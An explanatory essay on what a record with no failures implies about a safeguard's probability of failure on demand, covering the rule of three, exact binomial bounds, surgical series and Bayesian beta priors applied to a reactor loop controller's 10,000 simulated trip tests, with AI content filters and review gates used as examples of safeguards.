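# What a failure-free record says about a safeguard's probability of failure

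## Demands, failures and why zero failures is not zero risk

A safeguard is a device, program or person that has to act when something dangerous comes up. Examples are a fuse that breaks a circuit, a system that shuts down a reactor, and a filter that blocks a request for help with a weapon. Many safeguards rarely have to act, and some have no failures on record. Reliability engineers have long asked how far such a record justifies relying on the safeguard next time. The question matters in practice because assessors often ask for this kind of evidence. Safety-critical software that works on demand typically has to handle a preset number of random demands without failure, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

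Two examples of AI safeguards are a filter and a human review gate. The filter is a program that reads every message to a chatbot and blocks those that ask for, say, a recipe for a nerve agent. At the review gate, a person must approve each change an AI agent proposes to a company's software before it takes effect. The filter has to act only when a forbidden request arrives, and the reviewer has to refuse only when a proposed change is harmful. Each of these occasions is called a *demand*. The filter fails on a demand if it lets the request through, and the review gate fails if the reviewer approves the harmful change.

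The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that the safeguard fails on a demand drawn at random from those it will meet. Nobody can observe the pfd directly. A record shows only what happened on past demands.

The words "from those it will meet" matter because a pfd depends on both the safeguard and its *demand mix*, meaning the kinds of demand that occur and how often each occurs. Engineers call this mix the operational profile. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, defines it as the set of probabilities of all the input cases in a given range of uses. Suppose a filter catches every plainly worded forbidden request but misses one in ten of those that are disguised, perhaps as a scene from a novel. If a tenth of the forbidden requests are disguised, the pfd is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If half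 are disguised, the same filter has a pfd of 0.05.

Software failures can be given a probability because it is a matter of chance which demand comes next. The software itself does not wear out or slip at random. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, point out that a program in the same state always gives the same output for the same input, and that existing safety standards therefore set no probability targets for software. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, base their definition of the pfd on the chance in the demands. The program handles each possible input either correctly or incorrectly, inputs occur in operation with certain frequencies, and the pfd is the probability that an input picked with those frequencies is one the program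 handles incorrectly. A human reviewer adds a second source of chance, since the same person might catch a bad change one day and approve it another, and the pfd then averages over both sources.

A safeguard's record is counted in demands rather than hours because an hour in which nothing dangerous happens does not test the safeguard. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a household fuse, which has two functions: it carries current continuously, and it breaks the circuit when the current is too high. Years of normal use are evidence about the first function only. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accordingly has a separate scale for systems that seldom have to act. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists its levels as running from one failure in 10 uses, the least strict, to one in 10,000. An AI filter is like the fuse in that it runs all day but mostly lets harmless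 messages pass, which does not test whether it blocks dangerous ones.

### What counts as a demand

The most common mistake in counting demands is to include everything the safeguard processed. Kläs and colleagues avoid it in a paper on assurance cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Their example is a component of a self-driving car that decides from a camera image whether there is a stop sign at an intersection. The dangerous error is to report no sign when there is one, but this violates safety only if the component gives no warning that its answer may be wrong. A warning allows the rest of the car to slow down or hand control to the driver.

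An image without a stop sign cannot lead to a missed stop sign, so Kläs and colleagues say that testers need only images containing one to measure how often the recogniser misses signs. In an example that illustrates the method and does not use results from a real car, they set a target of 0.002 for the probability of a miss without a warning, and they want 99.99% confidence that the component meets it. Leaving the warnings aside at first, they calculate that the recogniser must miss fewer than 149 times on 100,000 images that all contain a stop sign. This limit on the sample miss rate, just under 0.15%, is stricter than the 0.2% permitted on the road because a sample can come out better than the truth by luck.

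Now suppose the testers had instead collected 100,000 ordinary road images, 500 of which showed a stop sign. The number of demands would be 500. The testers could use the other 99,500 images to estimate how often the recogniser reports a stop sign that isn't there, which is a separate error rate.

The same count applies to the two AI safeguards. If a filter has read ten million messages and 300 of them contained a forbidden request, its record is 300 demands long. A reviewer at the review gate who has approved 4,000 changes, all harmless, has faced no demands. The log would look the same if the reviewer had approved every change without reading it.

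### Why the obvious estimate fails

Dividing the number of failures by the number of demands gives a tolerable estimate of a pfd when there have been failures. For example, 3 failures in 1,000 demands suggest a pfd near 0.003. With no failures, the estimate is 0 regardless of the number of demands. It is the same for 10 failure-free demands as for 10,000, even though the longer record is much stronger evidence that the pfd is low.

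People do conclude that a record of zero failures means zero risk. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) begins with a Canadian television broadcast from June 2013. In it, a proponent of a gas pipeline called the safety of a series of its joints "absolute" because no incident had been recorded at the site. An opponent replied that the risk could not be zero, only very small. The opponent was right, but planners need a numerical estimate of how small.

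An estimate of zero also distorts later risk calculations. Risk analysts commonly multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do, so a probability of zero gives a risk of zero however great the harm. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, object to the zero estimate because it removes the consequences of the event from the analysis. A leak that would take a day to repair and an explosion that would kill a hundred people would both have a calculated risk of zero.

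Some analysts avoid an estimate of zero by pretending that there was one failure, which gives 1/n. Others assume that the next demand will fail and use 1/(n + 1). Breitung and Maes object that these methods treat a record with no failures almost the same as a record with one. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the second method gives 1/1,001, while a record with one real failure in 1,000 gives 1/1,000. Quigley and Revie propose a smaller figure, roughly 1/(2.5n), from a method that also works when there are failures. That comes to 0.04 after 10 failure-free demands and 0.00004 after 10,000, so unlike an estimate of zero, it depends on the length of the record.

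These are all single best guesses, though. For someone relying on a safeguard, it is more useful to know how bad the safeguard could be and still have produced this record.

### A safeguard that fails 1 time in 100

Imagine an urn that holds 99 white balls and 1 black ball. Each ball stands for one of 100 equally frequent kinds of demand, and the safeguard fails only on the kind that the black ball stands for. Each demand is like drawing a ball at random and then putting it back. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is therefore 0.01.

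The chance of a white ball on one draw is 0.99. The chance of two in a row is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and the chance of a hundred in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, which is about 0.37. So a safeguard that fails 1 time in 100 will get through 100 demands without a failure about 37% of the time. For a pfd of p and a record of n demands the general formula, as Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give it, is

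(1 − p)ⁿ

If 100 companies each had a filter of this quality that had faced 100 demands, around 37 of them could truthfully report that their filter had never failed, even though their filters were no better than those of the other 63.

With a pfd of 1 in 100, the first failure comes, on average, at the hundredth demand. Ladkin and Littlewood derive this average from the probability that the first failure falls exactly on demand k, which is (1 − p)^(k − 1) × p, where p is the pfd. The mean of that distribution is 1/p. The distribution is lopsided, so the first failure comes by demand 69 more often than not, but a minority of very long clean runs pulls the average up to 100.

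Nor does a clean run alter the urn. After a hundred white balls the black one is still in there, and the chance of drawing it next is still 1 in 100. A failure is not overdue, and the safeguard has not improved. What the run can change is how plausible an observer should find the various values of p, and the extent of that change depends heavily on n:

| True pfd | Chance of no failure in 10 demands | In 100 demands | In 1,000 demands |
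|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.003% | practically nil |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A hundred clean demands are very strong evidence against a pfd of 1 in 10, because a safeguard that bad would almost never produce such a record. They are weak evidence against 1 in 100, since a safeguard with that pfd would produce a clean record about 37% of the time. (The probability is about 1/e, or 37%, whenever n equals 1/p and p is small.) They barely help to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from zero, because a safeguard with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 would have the same clean record nine times out of ten. To set an upper limit on the pfd, one chooses in advance how improbable a clean record has to be before rejecting the p behind it, often 5%, and solves the formula for p.

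### The assumptions behind the formula

The rules for drawing balls from the urn justify multiplying 0.99 by itself a hundred times. For a real safeguard, somebody has to argue that similar rules hold. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) stress that any statistical model of a safeguard's failures is a postulate, even where there are good practical reasons for it. The standard model needs four assumptions, which Ladkin and Littlewood list as conditions an assessor has to establish before using the mathematics.

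The formula assumes that the pfd is constant throughout the record, because it uses the same p for every demand. In the urn, the balls keep their colours between draws. The filter must keep the same model and settings throughout and face the same general kind of forbidden requests. At the review gate, reviewers must work with the same care and the same instructions throughout.

Multiplying the probabilities requires demands to be independent, meaning that the result of one demand does not change the probability of failure on another. In the urn example, the person puts each ball back and shakes the urn before drawing again. Salako and Zhao consider independence a reasonable assumption when demands are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively return to their starting state between demands. A reactor shutdown system that resets after each use comes close to this. For a filter,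 independence would mean, among other things, that once the pfd is known, one forbidden request getting through does not change the probability that the next one will.

The record must have the same mix of demands as future use, because it covers the past and the pfd that matters is about the future. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions of inputs be identical, and say that similar is not enough. When the record comes from a test, the testers have to arrange the match, which Strigini and Littlewood describe as selecting test cases with the same probabilities as they have in real operation. For the stop-sign recogniser, which is intended for use on public streets in Germany, the testers need a representative sample of German stop signs. They also need images that the developers did not use in building the component, since its performance on familiar images is a poor guide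 to its performance on new ones.

The formula assumes that the record includes every failure, so each of the n successes must really have been a success. Testers call whatever decides between success and failure an *oracle*. For the stop-sign images, people supply the oracle in advance by labelling each picture, so Kläs and colleagues require the labels to be correct. A live filter has no such labels. If it lets a forbidden request through, the failure enters the log only if someone later recognises that the request was forbidden.

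## Surgery without a complication: the exact bound and the rule of three

Doctors often have to interpret a clean record when few patients have had a new treatment. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand discussed this problem in the medical journal JAMA in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback retell one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002). Radiologists had begun to use a new contrast agent, a substance they inject so that organs show up better on a scan. The old agent had caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients to receive the new one had a reaction.

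These 167 patients are too few to show that the new agent is safer. If it were exactly as dangerous as the old one, with a rate of 0.0015 reactions per patient, the chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients would still be 0.9985¹⁶⁷, or about 78%.

Keyhole surgery was booming by the 1990s, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues complained in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) that surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications, as if this proved the operations safe. They wanted surgeons to give an upper limit on the risk alongside the zero count. In this report's terms, each operation is a demand, a complication is a failure, and the risk of a complication is the pfd.

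### Deriving the exact bound

If p is the risk of a complication in each operation, the chance of n operations in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, as with the urn. For the 167 patients, that chance is 19% if the risk is 1%, and 3.4% if the risk is 2%. With the usual 5% cut-off, the upper limit is the risk between 1% and 2% at which the chance is exactly 5%.

To find that risk, write α for the 5% and set the formula equal to it:

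(1 − p)ⁿ = α

Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = α^(1/n), and so

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For the contrast agent, 0.05^(1/167) is 0.9822, so the upper limit is 1.78%, or 178 reactions per 10,000 patients. This is about twelve times the rate with the old agent. The radiologists could not claim that the new agent was safer, or even rule out that it was ten times worse.

This limit is the *exact binomial bound* for a record with no failures. It is a special case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which also covers records with failures. Scholz (2007) derives the method in detail. The *confidence level* is 1 − α, so α = 0.05 gives a 95% bound.

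The mathematics doesn't require α to be 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (2004), a guide to planning the first small trials of a treatment, contains the same derivation and plots the bound for α = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25. After 10 patients without an adverse event, these choices give upper limits of 25.9%, 20.6% and 12.9%. The evidence is the same in each case, and the limit halves only because the analyst has accepted a greater chance of being wrong. An upper limit therefore means little without its confidence level.

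### The rule of three

Few surgeons will work out a hundredth root in their heads, but logarithms lead to a shortcut. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p (for p = 0.01, it is −0.01005). Substituting −p gives np ≈ 2.996, and rounding up gives p ≈ 3/n. After n operations without a complication, the 95% upper limit on the risk is therefore about 3 in n, a result called the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence. For 90% the numerator would be 2.30, and for 99% it would be 4.61.

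According to Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule's origin is unknown, but medical authors were discussing it by 1975. Eypasch and colleagues quoted Hanley and Lippman-Hand's version to surgeons twelve years after it was published. Drug companies now use the rule to meet regulatory requirements when a feared side effect has not appeared in their trials.

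The rule also depends on one method of calculating confidence limits. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) traces it to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit and shows that no other popular frequentist method leads to it. The most familiar textbook method takes the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. It fails here because, with no complications, the observed rate and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero.

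The table compares the rule with the exact bound at 95% confidence.

| Operations without a complication | Exact upper limit | 3/n | Excess of 3/n over the exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% | 33% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 16% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Ludbrook and Lew criticised the rule in 2009 as a poor approximation for small samples. The table shows that they are right about the smallest ones. After 5 operations the rule overstates the exact limit by a third, after 3 it gives 100%, and after 2 it gives an impossible 150%. By 30 operations the difference is half a percentage point, and it keeps shrinking roughly as 1/n². Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule only for more than 30 operations, although they note that it is still fairly close at 20.

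The error is also always in the cautious direction, because 3/n is higher than the exact limit at every n. A surgeon who uses the rule on a short series will therefore overstate the worst case, but can avoid this by using the exact formula on any calculator. Even with the exact formula, a short series is not informative. After ten operations without a complication, the exact limit still allows for complications in a quarter of patients.

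### One-sided and two-sided limits

The bound so far is *one-sided*. It has only an upper limit, and the whole 5% is the allowed chance that this limit is too low. A standard 95% confidence interval is *two-sided*, with a 2.5% chance allowed for the lower limit being too high and 2.5% for the upper limit being too low.

With no complications, the lower limit is zero. An analyst who follows the two-sided convention still uses α = 0.025 for the upper limit. Since −ln 0.025 = 3.69, the shortcut becomes 3.69/n. After 100 operations without a complication, the exact two-sided upper limit is 3.62%, compared with 2.95% for the one-sided limit.

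The one-sided version suits people who ask only how bad the risk could be, because they don't need a lower limit. Either version is legitimate if the analyst labels it correctly, but medical papers still mix them up. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* (2026), a report on a device for hospital patients with incontinence, calculates the upper ends of two-sided 95% intervals as 3/n and calls this a conservative estimate. It is conservative for a one-sided limit, but the upper end of a two-sided interval should be about a fifth higher than 3/n.

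The choice between one-sided and two-sided limits can also affect how accurate the rule seems. After 10 operations, 3/n is 30%, which is well above the exact one-sided limit of 25.9% but slightly below the exact two-sided limit of 30.8%. The rule would seem too optimistic at most sample sizes if it were compared with two-sided limits.

### What 95% confidence says about one surgeon

A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a complication can report a 95% upper limit of 2.95% on the risk of one. The 95% means that if the same study were repeated many times, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true value. The calculation does not show a 95% probability that this surgeon's risk is below 2.95%, because a confidence interval is not itself a probability, as Hammad and colleagues explain.

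An example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that 1,000 surgeons each have a true complication risk of 3%, and that each has done 100 operations. About 48 of them will have had no complications, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.048. These surgeons calculate an upper limit of 2.95%, which is below their true risk. The other 952 or so have had at least one complication, and the full Clopper–Pearson method gives them limits of 4.7% or higher, all of which are correct. The method therefore gives a correct limit to about 95% of the surgeons, as it is designed to, but an incorrect one to every surgeon with a clean record.

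If the true risk is instead 1% for all of them, about 366 will have clean records, and all 366 will be right that their risk is below 2.95%. So the share of clean-record surgeons whose limit is correct can be anything from none to all, depending on the surgeons' true risks. Putting a probability on one surgeon's risk requires an assumption about what those risks are likely to be, which is the Bayesian approach.

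The 95% is also a minimum. Scholz calls the bounds exact in the sense that the lowest probability of covering the true value, over all possible true values, equals the stated confidence level. If the surgeons' true risk is 1%, the limit is always above it, because the lowest limit the method can give after 100 operations is 2.95%. The probability of coverage drops to 95% only for the least favourable risks, such as one just above 2.95%.

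The guarantee applies to everyone who uses the method, as a group, so it no longer holds if readers see only some of the results. In the first example, a journal that published only perfect series would print the results of the 48 surgeons whose limits are wrong and leave out the 952 whose limits are right. This is a serious concern for the kind of claim Eypasch and colleagues wrote about, because a surgeon has more reason to write up a perfect series than one with a death in it.

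### What surgeons can claim

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder, looking at injuries to a major blood vessel that cause the loss of a limb or death. None of the series contained such an injury, but the upper limits on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, which correspond to series of about 750 and 25 operations. One report had called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues judged such statements premature or even irresponsible when they rest on single studies. They add that the limit is higher for a smaller series because less is known, which does not mean that the surgeon is worse.

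Individual surgeons have used the rule to advise patients. *How to do it* (2011), a thyroid surgeon's account of his own early results, discusses the difficulty of getting a patient's informed consent when a complication is possible but the surgeon has never had one. His answer is to tell patients that, after n operations without the complication, the chance is less than one in n/3. A surgeon with 90 uneventful operations could give 1 in 30 as the upper limit, which is as accurate as saying "it has never happened to me" and much more informative.

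Before a surgeon gives such a figure, someone should check that the complication would have been noticed if it had occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a complication typically appears a month after surgery and the surgeon last sees patients after two weeks, 300 patients without a complication provide almost no evidence about it, even though the formula would still give a limit of 1%.

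The rule of three also limits only the long-run rate of complications, not their number in the next n operations. At a rate of exactly 3/n, the next n operations would bring three complications on average, and more than three about 35% of the time. Tuyl and colleagues found that the claim "no more than three in the next series of the same size" has a confidence of only 87.5% to 93.75%. A coin-tossing argument gives the same figures. If four complications are scattered at random over two equal series, the chance that all four fall in the second is 1/2⁴, or 6.25%, which leaves 93.75%. With three complications the chance is 1/2³, which leaves 87.5%. Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for predicting the number of complications.

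For very rare harms, a correct upper limit can still be too high to be useful to doctors. Hammad and colleagues imagine a drug company that has followed 6,000 patients for six months each without a case of liver failure. Those 3,000 patient-years of observation give an upper limit of 1 case per 1,000 patient-years. If the normal rate of liver failure is 1 case per 100,000 people per year, the company has ruled out only rates more than 100 times the normal one.

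The opposite mistake is to treat the limit as an estimate. Regulators direct companies to use the rule of three for side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale, and Hammad and colleagues warn that this can make a side effect look more frequent than it is. If a company tested a drug on 300 people and none had a particular reaction, the rule gives a limit of 1%, even if the true frequency is 1 in 100,000.

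Quigley, Revie and Dawson (2013) point out in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that the exaggeration grows when an analyst combines several limits. Suppose a surgeon has done 100 operations and none of ten possible complications has occurred. Each complication has an upper limit of 3%, and adding the ten limits gives 30%. But none of the 100 operations had any of the ten complications, so the upper limit on the risk of having at least one is still 3%. The sum is ten times too high because it assumes that all ten risks are at their upper limits at once.

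For this reason, Winkler and colleagues object to using upper limits as cautious estimates in later decisions. A hospital might be choosing between an established operation with a known complication rate of 2% and a new one with no complications in 100 patients. If it assumes a 3% rate for the new operation, it will keep the old one, even though 3% is close to the worst case consistent with the record and the new operation may well be safer. They think the hospital should weigh the whole range of possible risks, using everything it knows about the new operation, including what it knew before the first patient.

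## Ten thousand simulated demands at a test reactor: beta priors

To weigh the whole range of possible risks, as Winkler and colleagues advise, an analyst needs a probability distribution for the pfd and a rule for updating it as failure-free demands accumulate. In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) put a reactor's safety computer through 10,000 simulated accidents and reported no failures. The study shows how this method works and how much the answer depends on what counts as a failure.

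The computer serves the Advanced Test Reactor at Idaho National Laboratory, where researchers expose fuels and materials to radiation. Some of the experiments sit in loops of pressurised water that run through the reactor core. In one of these, Loop 2A, a loop controller keeps the water at the temperature, pressure and flow the experiment needs. If the water gets too hot, or its pressure or flow drops too low, the controller also sends a signal to shut down, or *trip*, the reactor. This protects the reactor as well as the experiment, because the reactor's power rises if water in the loop boils away. A demand is an accident in the loop that requires a trip, and the controller fails on a demand if it does not trip the reactor in time.

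### Drawing accidents by frequency

Analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that Loop 2A has about one such accident a year. Ten thousand real demands would take about 10,000 years, so the team simulated them.

They started from the reactor's risk model, which lists combinations of component failures that lead to an accident and estimates how often each occurs. They kept the 200 most frequent combinations, which make up 99% of the estimated total. For each test, a script picked one of these at random, with probability proportional to its frequency, and could pick the same one more than once. It also picked the details at random, such as how long a failing valve took to close, which ranged from 15 to 45 seconds. A physics program calculated the resulting temperatures, pressures and flows every tenth of a second, and a test computer turned them into electric currents like those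 from real sensors. These currents went into a development copy of the loop controller, which ran the same software as the one at the reactor.

If the risk model is right, sampling by frequency gives the test roughly the same mix of demands as real use. The failure of a single cooling-water pump accounts for 54% of the estimated accidents, and a faulty valve and a clogged flow element together account for another 32%. About 8,600 of the 10,000 tests would have started from one of these three faults. The rarest combination has a share of 0.0015%, so most runs of 10,000 tests would not include it. An accident that rare hardly affects the pfd, so the test can still estimate the pfd well without it, but the test provides almost no evidence about how the controller would handle that accident.

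Chu and colleagues list several ways the simulation was unrealistic. Every accident began at full power, the random details followed flat distributions for simplicity, and the physics program covered only part of the cooling system. They say the effect of such simplifications is difficult to quantify. They also left out very large pipe breaks, because the loop controller is too slow to deal with them and a separate plant protection system has to shut the reactor down.

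The controller's design documents set a target pfd of 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 demands. The number of tests follows from this target and the choice of prior, explained below. If the controller passed all 10,000 tests, its average estimated pfd would be almost exactly 10⁻⁴.

### The first run and a missing trip

To judge a test, the team had to work out when the controller should have tripped. For the first run, they calculated a time window by assuming that the controller reads its sensors exactly every 0.3 seconds. The controller tripped before the window in 964 tests and after it in 27. Most of the early trips were less than a second early, and the latest trip came 1.2 seconds after its window closed.

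In one more test, which simulated a pump failure, the controller did not trip at all, even though the sensor readings were clearly past the limit. The team ran the same accident another 100 times, and the controller tripped every time. They concluded that the test set-up was at fault and did not count the case. They had run that group of tests with an extra entry in the output file, which delayed every record by a millisecond.

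The 100 repeats can rule out a programming error that this accident always triggers, but they can't distinguish a glitch in the test equipment from a rare glitch in the controller. If a random fault made the controller miss one trip in 10,000, the rate in the design goal, we would expect about one miss in the first run and only a 1% chance of another in 100 repeats. The change in procedure is a reason to suspect the equipment. Even so, Chu and colleagues say in their appendix only that there could have been a problem with the set-up, while in their executive summary they treat the cause as established.

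### The rerun and the late trips

The number of unexplained early and late trips made the first run hard to interpret, so the team ran the same 10,000 accidents again with several changes. They calibrated the test equipment and the controller more precisely. They added a timing signal, which showed that the controller's reading cycle varies between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds. They also removed the artificial noise they had added to imitate imperfect sensors, reasoning that the test equipment's own inaccuracy would imitate sensor noise well enough.

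The success criterion also changed. A trip now counted as early if it came before two of the three sensors for any quantity had passed the limit, and as late if it came more than half a second after the third consecutive reading past the limit. The half-second came from Idaho staff's experience with the controller.

This time 9,939 trips fell inside the window, 16 were early and 45 were late. All the late trips came from the water temperature sensors at the loop's outlet, and all the early ones from the pressure sensors at its inlet. This pattern suggested a systematic measurement error. Idaho staff sent steady currents from the test computer and compared them with the values the controller read. The two differed slightly, and a straight line for each kind of sensor described the difference very well.

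When a temperature approaches its limit slowly, a slight difference in the reading can shift the trip by seconds. In one test from the first run, the controller tripped 4.6 seconds before the window opened, when the temperature was already within 0.1 °F of the limit. The team used the fitted lines to correct the inputs of all 10,000 tests and recalculated when each trip should have come. After the correction, none of the 45 late trips was late, and only four trips were still early, by at most 0.2 seconds. Chu and colleagues therefore attributed the anomalies to inaccurate hardware and recorded zero failures in 10,000 tests.

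### What the zero is worth

A statistical limit takes the number of failures as given. If analysts look for an innocent explanation whenever a test goes wrong, and accept any they find, they are much more likely to record zero failures than the formula assumes. The history of this test gives some cause for concern, but some details are reassuring.

The new criterion produced more late trips than the old one, 45 rather than 27, so it does not look like an attempt to remove them. The correction was based on separate measurements, and the team applied it to every test, including those the controller had passed. The early trips matter less because the study was about failures to trip, and a controller that trips slightly early has still shut the reactor down.

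The hardware explanation for the late trips is less convincing. Part of the inaccuracy came from the test computer, but part came from the controller's own input modules, which it would also have at the reactor. The team had also left the test equipment's inaccuracy in place to stand in for the noise of real sensors, so correcting for it afterwards removed the only sensor noise in the test.

A better argument for not counting the late trips is that they were probably not late enough to matter. The design documents allow 1.13 seconds for a high-temperature trip. Of the 45 trips, 44 came within 1.0 second of the first of three consecutive readings past the limit, and the other took 1.2 seconds. Idaho staff also told the Brookhaven team by telephone that they would accept a trip within 5 seconds, and all 45 met that deadline. The right deadline depends on how quickly the accident does damage,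 and the team did not have the engineering analysis that would have shown this.

The rerun had 45 late trips by the team's half-second deadline, one by the design requirement and none by the Idaho staff's 5-second deadline. I think zero is the most plausible count of dangerous delays, but the run did not test a criterion that the team had fixed in advance. To do that, the team would have needed to settle the deadline, the correction and the rule for excluding a test, and then do a third run with newly drawn accidents.

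The absence of failures is also evidence mainly about the software. Chu and colleagues say that the result can be used for the whole system, since they tested real hardware too. But in their own risk model, the probability that hardware faults disable the protective function is 7.2 × 10⁻³. At that rate, 10,000 demands would produce about 72 failures on average, and there would be almost no chance of seeing none. The tests probably hardly sampled such faults, because they used equipment that was working when the run began, whereas at the reactor a part may have broken unnoticed long before the accident.

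### Updating a beta distribution

Chu and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to estimate the pfd from the record of zero failures. The analyst first chooses a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of the pfd is before the test. Multiplying the prior at each value by the probability of the observed record given that value produces the *posterior*, which describes how plausible each value is after the test.

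The usual prior for a pfd is a beta distribution, written Beta(a,b). Its height at a value p is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

and its mean is a/(a + b). With a = b = 1, both exponents are zero and the distribution is flat, so that every pfd between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. This is the *uniform prior*. A smaller a puts more weight on values near zero, and so does a larger b.

The chance of n clean demands is (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the earlier sections. Multiplying the prior by this gives

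p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−1)

which is another beta distribution, Beta(a, b + n). Each clean demand just adds 1 to b. The mean falls from a/(a + b) to a/(a + b + n). A failure would add 1 to a instead, so x failures in n demands give Beta(a + x, b + n − x).

With the uniform prior and 10,000 clean tests, the posterior is Beta(1, 10,001), and its mean is 1/10,002, or 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. The 95% upper limit is the value that the pfd has a 95% probability of being below. For the uniform prior it is

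1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1))

which comes to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. This is the exact bound from the surgery section with one extra clean demand, so the rule of three works here too. Unlike the surgeon's bound, though, this limit does support a probability statement about the one controller in question, provided that the analyst accepts the uniform prior.

The same formula shows what the disputed cases are worth. The table uses the uniform prior throughout.

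| What counts as a failure | Failures in 10,000 tests | Mean pfd | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the official result) | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The missing trip in the first run | 1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The 45 late trips in the rerun | 45 | 46 × 10⁻⁴ | about 60 × 10⁻⁴ |

Chu and colleagues themselves give the figures for the late trips, as an estimate for the hardware. Counting the late trips makes the mean 46 times higher. Counting the single missing trip only doubles it, but that still leaves the controller well short of its goal. The team could not lower the failure rate by pooling the two runs and claiming one failure in 20,000 demands, because the second run repeated the same accidents instead of sampling new ones.

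### A mean of 10⁻⁴ is not a limit of 10⁻⁴

It is easy to read a mean of 10⁻⁴ as proof that the controller has met its goal. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 clean tests is

1 − 0.9999^10,001 = 0.63

This leaves a 37% probability that the controller is worse than its goal. The result isn't specific to this reactor. Whenever the number of clean tests is about 1 divided by the target, the uniform prior gives a mean close to the target and a probability of about 63% that the pfd is below it. (The figure is above 50% because the posterior has a long tail of high values, which pulls the mean above the middle of the distribution. Half of the probability lies below 0.69 × 10⁻⁴.)

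The posterior mean is the right number for some purposes, because it is the probability that the safeguard fails on the next demand, averaged over the possible values of the pfd. To estimate how often accidents in the loop will coincide with a failed trip, an analyst can multiply one accident a year by 10⁻⁴. Using the upper limit of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ instead would triple the answer, the kind of exaggeration that Winkler and colleagues object to.

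Someone who has to certify that the pfd is no higher than 10⁻⁴ needs the upper limit. Under the uniform prior, it would take about 30,000 clean tests to bring the 95% limit down to the goal, three times as many as the team ran. Chu and colleagues include the formula for this, but they chose the number of tests by the mean. (How to plan a test around future clean demands is a separate problem, which comes up with the next reactor.)

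At this reactor, the difference has little effect on safety. The plant protection system backs up the loop controller, so failures of the controller's protective function account for less than 2% of the estimated frequency of core damage. Chu and colleagues note that a larger failure probability would hardly change the total frequency and that fewer tests might have been enough.

### The Jeffreys prior

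Another common choice is the *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which is high near 0 and near 1 and low in between. Chu and colleagues used the uniform prior, but they mention that a 2002 handbook in the same series of regulatory reports recommends the Jeffreys prior. The table compares the two after 10,000 tests without a failure.

| Prior | Posterior | Mean pfd | 95% upper limit | Probability that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ |
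|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 10,001) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 63% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(0.5, 10,000.5) | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 84% |

The Jeffreys prior gives half the mean that the uniform prior does, so it would also have halved the number of tests needed to reach a given mean. A mean of 10⁻⁴ takes 9,998 failure-free tests with the uniform prior and 4,999 with the Jeffreys prior.

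Both priors make a very reliable safeguard improbable before any tests, although analysts call them *noninformative*, meaning that they are supposed to let the data determine the result. The uniform prior gives a 0.01% probability that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.64%. Both also give a 50% probability that the controller fails on more than half of its demands, which no engineer would believe of a working reactor system.

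### Priors as extra demands

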